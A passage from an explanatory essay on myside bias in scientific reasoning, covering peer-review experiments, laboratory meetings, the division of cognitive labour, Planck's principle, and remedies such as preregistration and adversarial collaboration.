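| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Reviewers who noticed an error | 3 of 12 | 5 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The reviewers who saw no results served as the neutral comparison group that the death-penalty experiments lacked. They rated the methods about halfway between the ratings of the other two groups, which suggests that reviewers were too lenient when the results were welcome and too harsh when they weren't. But the groups were so small that Mahoney could be confident only of the difference between the other two.

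Mahoney made the error in the last row by accident when he wrote that the experimenters had divided eight children into groups of three. Reviewers who disliked the results were much more likely to notice it, so on this point their bias made them better reviewers. Similarly, Dawson's participants solved the card task when they wanted the rule to be false.

Reviewers can be less critical of some results even when they have no theory to defend. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a randomised trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read a paper that reported either a positive finding or no difference. Those who read the no-difference version found more errors and recommended the paper less often. A preference for positive findings can't explain Mahoney's result, because both versions of his graph showed a clear difference.

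Mahoney studied only behaviourists, but in 1993 Jonathan Koehler compared two opposing camps. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post, he wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, and about a third replied. They rated an invented study of telepathy, which was either well or badly designed and found either evidence of telepathy or none. Both camps gave higher ratings to studies that agreed with them. The sceptics did so slightly more, but the difference was only marginally significant.

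The sceptics may have had good reason. Someone who thinks telepathy nearly impossible should suspect a hidden flaw in any study that finds it, as the sceptic about the drinking water suspected the inspector. Mercier and Heintz (2013), in *Scientists’ Argumentative Reasoning*, accept this and look for details that are harder to excuse. Mahoney's reviewers gave papers with unwelcome results lower marks even for data presentation (2.6 against 4.3). In Koehler's study, the gap between welcome and unwelcome results was wider on vaguer criteria, which leave more room for excuses. Koehler's result is weaker evidence, because a reasonable person also relies more on prior beliefs when there is less other information.

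### Colleagues as critics

Mercier and Heintz think science succeeds because of how scientists deal with each other, even if scientists are as biased as everyone else. Scientists defend their own ideas, their colleagues look for the flaws, and both sides accept in advance that experiments can settle some disagreements. Scientists also work harder on their arguments before presenting them because they know their colleagues will be critical.

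The best evidence on this comes from the psychologist Kevin Dunbar, who spent a year in leading American molecular biology laboratories and recorded their weekly meetings. Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues analysed 12 of these meetings in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (2004). The scientists at the meetings discussed 417 results, and more than half (223) went against their predictions. In 196 of these cases (88%), they first blamed the method, for instance the temperature at which they had incubated a sample.

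Mercier and Heintz doubt that so many of the experiments were faulty, and take the figure as a sign of myside bias. The scientists followed up 154 of the surprising results, and 84 recurred. The other 70 did not, so the scientists may have been right to suspect the method in nearly half of these cases. They were too quick to blame it, but checking for a mistake before revising a theory is sensible. When a surprising result recurred, they changed their approach, offering a theoretical explanation for 51 of the 84.

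In *How scientists think*, Dunbar describes even less resistance. At four meetings of one laboratory, scientists presented 18 unexpected findings and made little attempt to explain them away. The unexpected findings led to 176 exchanges with colleagues, while the 22 expected findings led to 23. This fits poorly with Mercier and Heintz's view that individuals make excuses until others stop them, though four meetings are a small sample.

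Colleagues did correct each other. At one meeting, a researcher working on HIV drew 11 conclusions from his data, and the others narrowed, extended, replaced or rejected seven of them. At another, a researcher reported on two kinds of immune cell, one that causes disease in the heart and one that causes it in the joints. He had expected each kind to go only to the place where it causes disease, but he found both kinds in both places. The head of the laboratory asked what the two had in common. Over the next few rounds of discussion, the group worked out that entering an organ and starting the disease there must be two separate processes, not one as everyone had assumed.

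People at that meeting contributed pieces of an explanation, and nobody was defending a rival theory. In the HIV laboratory, about 30% of the inferences combined premises from more than one person. Some of the benefit of meetings therefore comes from pooling knowledge rather than from criticism. Dunbar asked the researcher several times over the next nine months how the discovery came about, but he never recalled that the group had reasoned it out together. Memories like his may help explain why people still think scientists make discoveries alone.

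Senior scientists made fewer excuses for awkward results than junior ones. Mercier and Heintz suggest that the senior scientists had learned to anticipate their colleagues' objections. Dunbar instead proposes that people who have seen many unexpected findings develop ways of dealing with them, even if nobody objects.

### Dividing the work

Colleagues can compare two theories only if somebody has developed both. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, takes his example from chemistry. In the 1770s almost every chemist in Europe believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, but by 1804 chemists had abandoned the theory. In a passage quoted in the forum post *research motivations and the division of cognitive labor*, Kitcher imagines that a single experiment by Antoine Lavoisier tips the evidence from slightly favouring phlogiston to 51% against it. Every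 rational chemist would soon change sides. Each would be right to do so, but the profession as a whole would be unwise to abandon a theory that still had a 49% chance of being true.

Suppose theory A has a 60% chance of being true and theory B a 40% chance, and ten researchers can work on either. If n of them work on the true theory, the chance that they establish it is 1 − 0.7ⁿ. When all ten choose A, they have a 58% chance of success, since 0.6 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) = 0.58. When six choose A and four choose B, the chance rises to 83%. The tenth researcher on A adds less than one percentage point to the chance of success, while the first on B adds 12.

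Myside bias could produce a split like this without any planning if six people happened to start out believing A and four believing B. Ambition can also produce one. Suppose the researchers who establish a theory share the credit equally. The last two columns show each person's chance of success divided by the number of people sharing the credit.

| Working on A and B | Chance that someone succeeds | Expected credit for each person on A | Expected credit for each person on B |
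|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 58% | 5.8% | – |
| 9 and 1 | 70% | 6.4% | 12.0% |
| 7 and 3 | 81% | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| 6 and 4 | 83% | 8.8% | 7.6% |

When everyone works on A, anyone who moves to B doubles their expected credit. People who care only about credit will keep moving until seven are on A and three on B. Nobody gains by moving after that, because an eighth person on A would expect 7.1% of the credit and a fourth on B would expect 7.6%. The group succeeds 81% of the time, nearly as often as with the best split, and nobody needs to be biased. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, adds that institutions can also divide up the work, for example when a funding body pays for an unpopular approach.

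Myside bias also can't create a variety of views in a group that already agrees. If all ten researchers learned theory A from the same teacher, the bias would keep all ten in favor of A.

### When stubbornness helps

In 1954 the American doctor Eddy Palmer examined more than a thousand stomach biopsies and found no bacteria. Most researchers then gave up the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the early 1980s, and in 2005 they won the Nobel Prize for showing it was right. The philosopher Kevin Zollman uses this case to argue that scientists can respond to evidence too quickly.

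Suppose an old treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 55%, but nobody knows the new one's cure rate yet. If doctors drop the new treatment when it cures fewer than half of the first ten patients, they will drop it 26% of the time and never find out that it was better. If four hospitals each try it on ten patients and ignore one another's results, the chance that all four drop it is only about 0.5% (0.26⁴), so at least one will almost always go on collecting evidence.

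Zollman found something similar in a 2010 computer model, in which simulated scientists chose whichever option currently looked best and learned from each other's results. They did better with less information about others' work, or with more extreme initial beliefs, because either kept several approaches going for longer. But he warns against combining the two: "Both together make the diversity too stable" (quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*). Scientists then keep disagreeing after the evidence should have settled the matter.

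In 2024 Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor built confirmation bias into a model of this kind. A moderate bias helped the group, because people kept testing theories they would otherwise have dropped. A stronger bias made people ignore theories they didn't currently favour, and the community could split into camps that no longer learned from each other.

These models show what is possible, but not how much bias real scientists should have. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and O'Connor found in 2017 that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, for example because the options are nearly equal or there are few researchers. Experiments with people have also produced conflicting results. In one by Winter Mason and colleagues, described in Smart's *Mandevillian intelligence* (2017), participants looked for the number with the highest score and could see their neighbours' guesses.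 When the scores had a single peak, the networks that spread information fastest did best. When there were several peaks, fast networks risked settling on a lower one. But when Mason and Duncan Watts ran a similar experiment with a more complex problem in 2012, the fast networks did best there too.

Stubborn scientists are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and it is hard to tell which while a dispute is going on. Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching drops of oil, and in 1913 he reported only 58 of his 140 observations. He was nevertheless right that there is a single smallest charge, and he went on to win a Nobel Prize. His rival Felix Ehrenhaft had started with the same belief, but he followed his own data to the wrong conclusion that smaller charges existed. Mercier and Heintz contrast this case with that of the chemist Linus Pauling, who believed that vitamin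 C could treat cancer. Pauling published mathematical criteria for a sound clinical trial, and the only trial that failed to meet them was the one that had done most to discredit his view.

### Do opponents have to die?

Mercier and Heintz's account requires scientists to give up a losing theory eventually, because otherwise the division of work would never produce an agreed answer. The physicist Max Planck thought that scientists don't give up losing theories, and that a new scientific truth wins because "its opponents eventually die" and a new generation grows up with it.

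The historical studies that Mercier and Heintz review found that young scientists are barely more likely than old ones to accept new theories quickly. If Planck were right, the difference would be large. Geologists developed the theory of plate tectonics in the mid-1960s, and by the end of the 1970s nearly 90% of American geologists in one survey considered it established. Geologists had rejected the related idea of continental drift for decades, arguably with good reason, because the evidence was still weak. Most leading mathematicians accepted Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem within a few years, although it wrecked a major research programme. Mercier and Heintz expect mathematicians to agree fastest because they share so many beliefs about what counts as a good argument.

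Scientists might also adopt a theory because prestigious colleagues have. Mercier and Heintz reply that scientists have to work with the theory, which would be difficult if they didn't understand the reasons for it. They also admit that after an argument has convinced some people in private, they may keep resisting it in public for the sake of their careers.

Deaths do seem to affect who enters a field, which is different from Planck's point about whether anyone in it changes their mind. In 2019 the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin published a study of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After such a death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the field, while other researchers published about 8% more, and their extra papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The economists found little sign that the dead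 scientists had used their control of journals or grants to keep rivals out. Outsiders apparently preferred not to challenge them. This is closer to Dutilh Novaes's point that many arguments fail before anyone has considered them.

In a 2021 study, Alex McDiarmid and colleagues asked research psychologists how large they thought certain effects were, before and after four large projects tried to replicate them. The psychologists changed their minds about as much as they had predicted they would, though less than Bayes' rule required if they trusted the results. They were no more critical of replications that threatened their beliefs than of others, and those with a personal stake in an effect changed their minds as readily as those without one.

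These psychologists were much fairer than Mahoney's reviewers, probably in part because the replication projects were large and had published their methods beforehand, which left less to object to. The psychologists were also reporting their own beliefs, and nobody had asked them to list a paper's faults.

### Newton and Darwin on their own

According to the theory, people who reason alone mostly find support for what they already think. Some of the greatest scientific work seems to contradict this. Newton made many of his early discoveries in isolation, and Darwin spent years on natural selection with little criticism from others.

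Science can succeed partly because much scientific thinking isn't reasoning as Mercier and Sperber define it. A scientist who pictures how the parts of a machine move, or how a planet falls towards the sun, is making inferences without weighing reasons. Scientists reason when they have to show that an idea is right, and Mercier and Heintz argue that even a solitary scientist does this with an audience in mind. Darwin, for example, knew the consequences of presenting a weak case. Scientists can also predict objections better than Martin could predict Sarah's, because they share their colleagues' training and standards, so an objection that occurs to one of them will probably occur to others.

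Mercier and Heintz say that Newton's standards dropped when he expected no critics. The *Principia*, which he wrote for publication, contains mathematical proofs, while his private notes on alchemy contain vague allegories. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because alchemists wrote in allegories by convention, many of the notes are extracts from other people's books, and nobody could have given a mathematical proof in alchemy.

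Darwin noticed his own bias and found a way round it. In his autobiography he said that whenever he came across a fact that counted against his conclusions, he wrote it down at once, because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones. He also discussed his theory with the botanist Joseph Hooker for years before publishing it, and he devoted a chapter of *On the Origin of Species* to difficulties with the theory.

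The mathematician Andrew Wiles worked almost alone, and mostly in secret, for seven years on a proof of Fermat's last theorem. He announced it in 1993 without having noticed a serious gap, which was found only when Nicholas Katz, who was checking the manuscript, asked about one of the steps. Wiles repaired the proof the following year with the help of his former student Richard Taylor.

This answer makes the theory less distinctive. Mercier and Heintz acknowledge that they are more optimistic about people's ability to anticipate objections than Mercier and Sperber were in 2011. If training and a demanding audience can teach people to criticise their own ideas, solitary reasoning can work well, as the classical view says it should. The argumentative theory then has to explain why solitary reasoning works so much less well for everyone else. Its explanation is that most people rarely face such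 an audience.

### Peer review, preregistration and adversarial collaboration

Mercier and Heintz explain the unfairness of Mahoney's reviewers the same way Mercier explains biased assimilation. A reviewer thinks of objections, and the author isn't there to answer them. If they are right, journals should let authors and reviewers talk before the reviewers decide.

Discussion among reviewers is less clearly useful. In 2017 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had four panels of experienced reviewers assess the same grant applications. Discussion brought the members of each panel closer to agreement but moved the panels further apart, so the reviewers were not simply converging on the right verdict. Mahoney's reviewers had expected to agree fairly closely on whether to publish, with a correlation of about .72, but the actual correlation was .30.

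Criticism of the reviews may help. At a large machine-learning conference in 2025, Nitya Thakkar and colleagues randomly chose reviews to receive automated comments about vague or mistaken passages. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews, and blinded judges considered the revised versions more informative. Authors and reviewers also had longer discussions afterwards. The experiment didn't show whether the conference accepted better papers.

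A more drastic remedy is to judge a study before anyone knows its results. Mahoney's reviewers were nearly as favourable to a paper without results as to one with results they liked. Some journals now offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan and the journal promises to publish whatever the researchers find. In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues found that 44% of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Some of this gap may be because researchers use registered reports for ideas they have doubts about.

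Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plans before they collect data, addresses the author's own bias. It makes it harder for researchers to look at the results and then justify whichever analysis gives the answer they prefer. But the plan has to be specific. In 2024 Abel Brodeur and colleagues found that preregistration alone did not reduce signs of selective reporting in economics experiments, while a detailed analysis plan did.

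In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree design a study together and say beforehand which results would count against each side's view. Each side hears the other's criticism while there is still time to change the study. Daniel Kahneman, who promoted the method, had reported with Angus Deaton in 2010 that happiness stops rising with income above about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth later reported that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral party, and reported in 2023 that happiness levels off only among roughly the least happy fifth of people.

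The most ambitious example so far is a test of two leading theories of consciousness, published in Nature in 2025 by a large group called the Cogitate Consortium. Supporters of both theories had agreed on the predictions, and other laboratories recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images. Global neuronal workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the front of the brain when an image disappeared, but this was mostly absent. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back would stay synchronised for as long as the image lasted, but they did not. Neither side gave up its theory. After the first results came out in 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

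Nelson Cowan and colleagues, who ran a long adversarial collaboration on memory, wrote in 2020 that senior researchers will rarely abandon their theories, but that their views become more alike as they adjust them to fit the same growing body of evidence. Such collaborations also give other scientists results that both sides accept as valid. According to the argumentative theory, these scientists are the most likely to change their minds, because they have no case to defend.

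### What philosophers had already said

Much of this advice is older than the argumentative theory. Karl Popper argued in the 1940s that science is objective because scientists criticise one another in public, so individual scientists don't need to be impartial. He later added that science needs some dogmatism, since people who give in to criticism too easily never find out how strong their theories are. In 1990 Helen Longino argued that for criticism to work, a community must have places to publish it and must respond to it, and its members must share some standards and treat one another as intellectual equals.

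Someone could accept all of this and still hold the classical view of reasoning. The argumentative theory adds the psychological claim that bias in defending one's own ideas and fairness in judging other people's are both normal features of the same ability. If that is right, telling scientists to be more objective should achieve less than giving them better critics. Mercier and Heintz also make predictions that don't follow from Popper or Longino. For example, a new theory should spread faster through conversation than through journals, so where scientists work should affect which theories they accept.

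Assumptions that scientists share are a problem for both the philosophers and the psychologists. Longino discusses male anthropologists who explained human evolution mainly by men's hunting, and who read ancient stone tools as hunting equipment. In the 1970s, other researchers, many of them women, pointed out that early humans could have used the same tools to gather and prepare plants. Until then, the anthropologists' colleagues had checked their work carefully but had seen no reason to question an assumption they shared.
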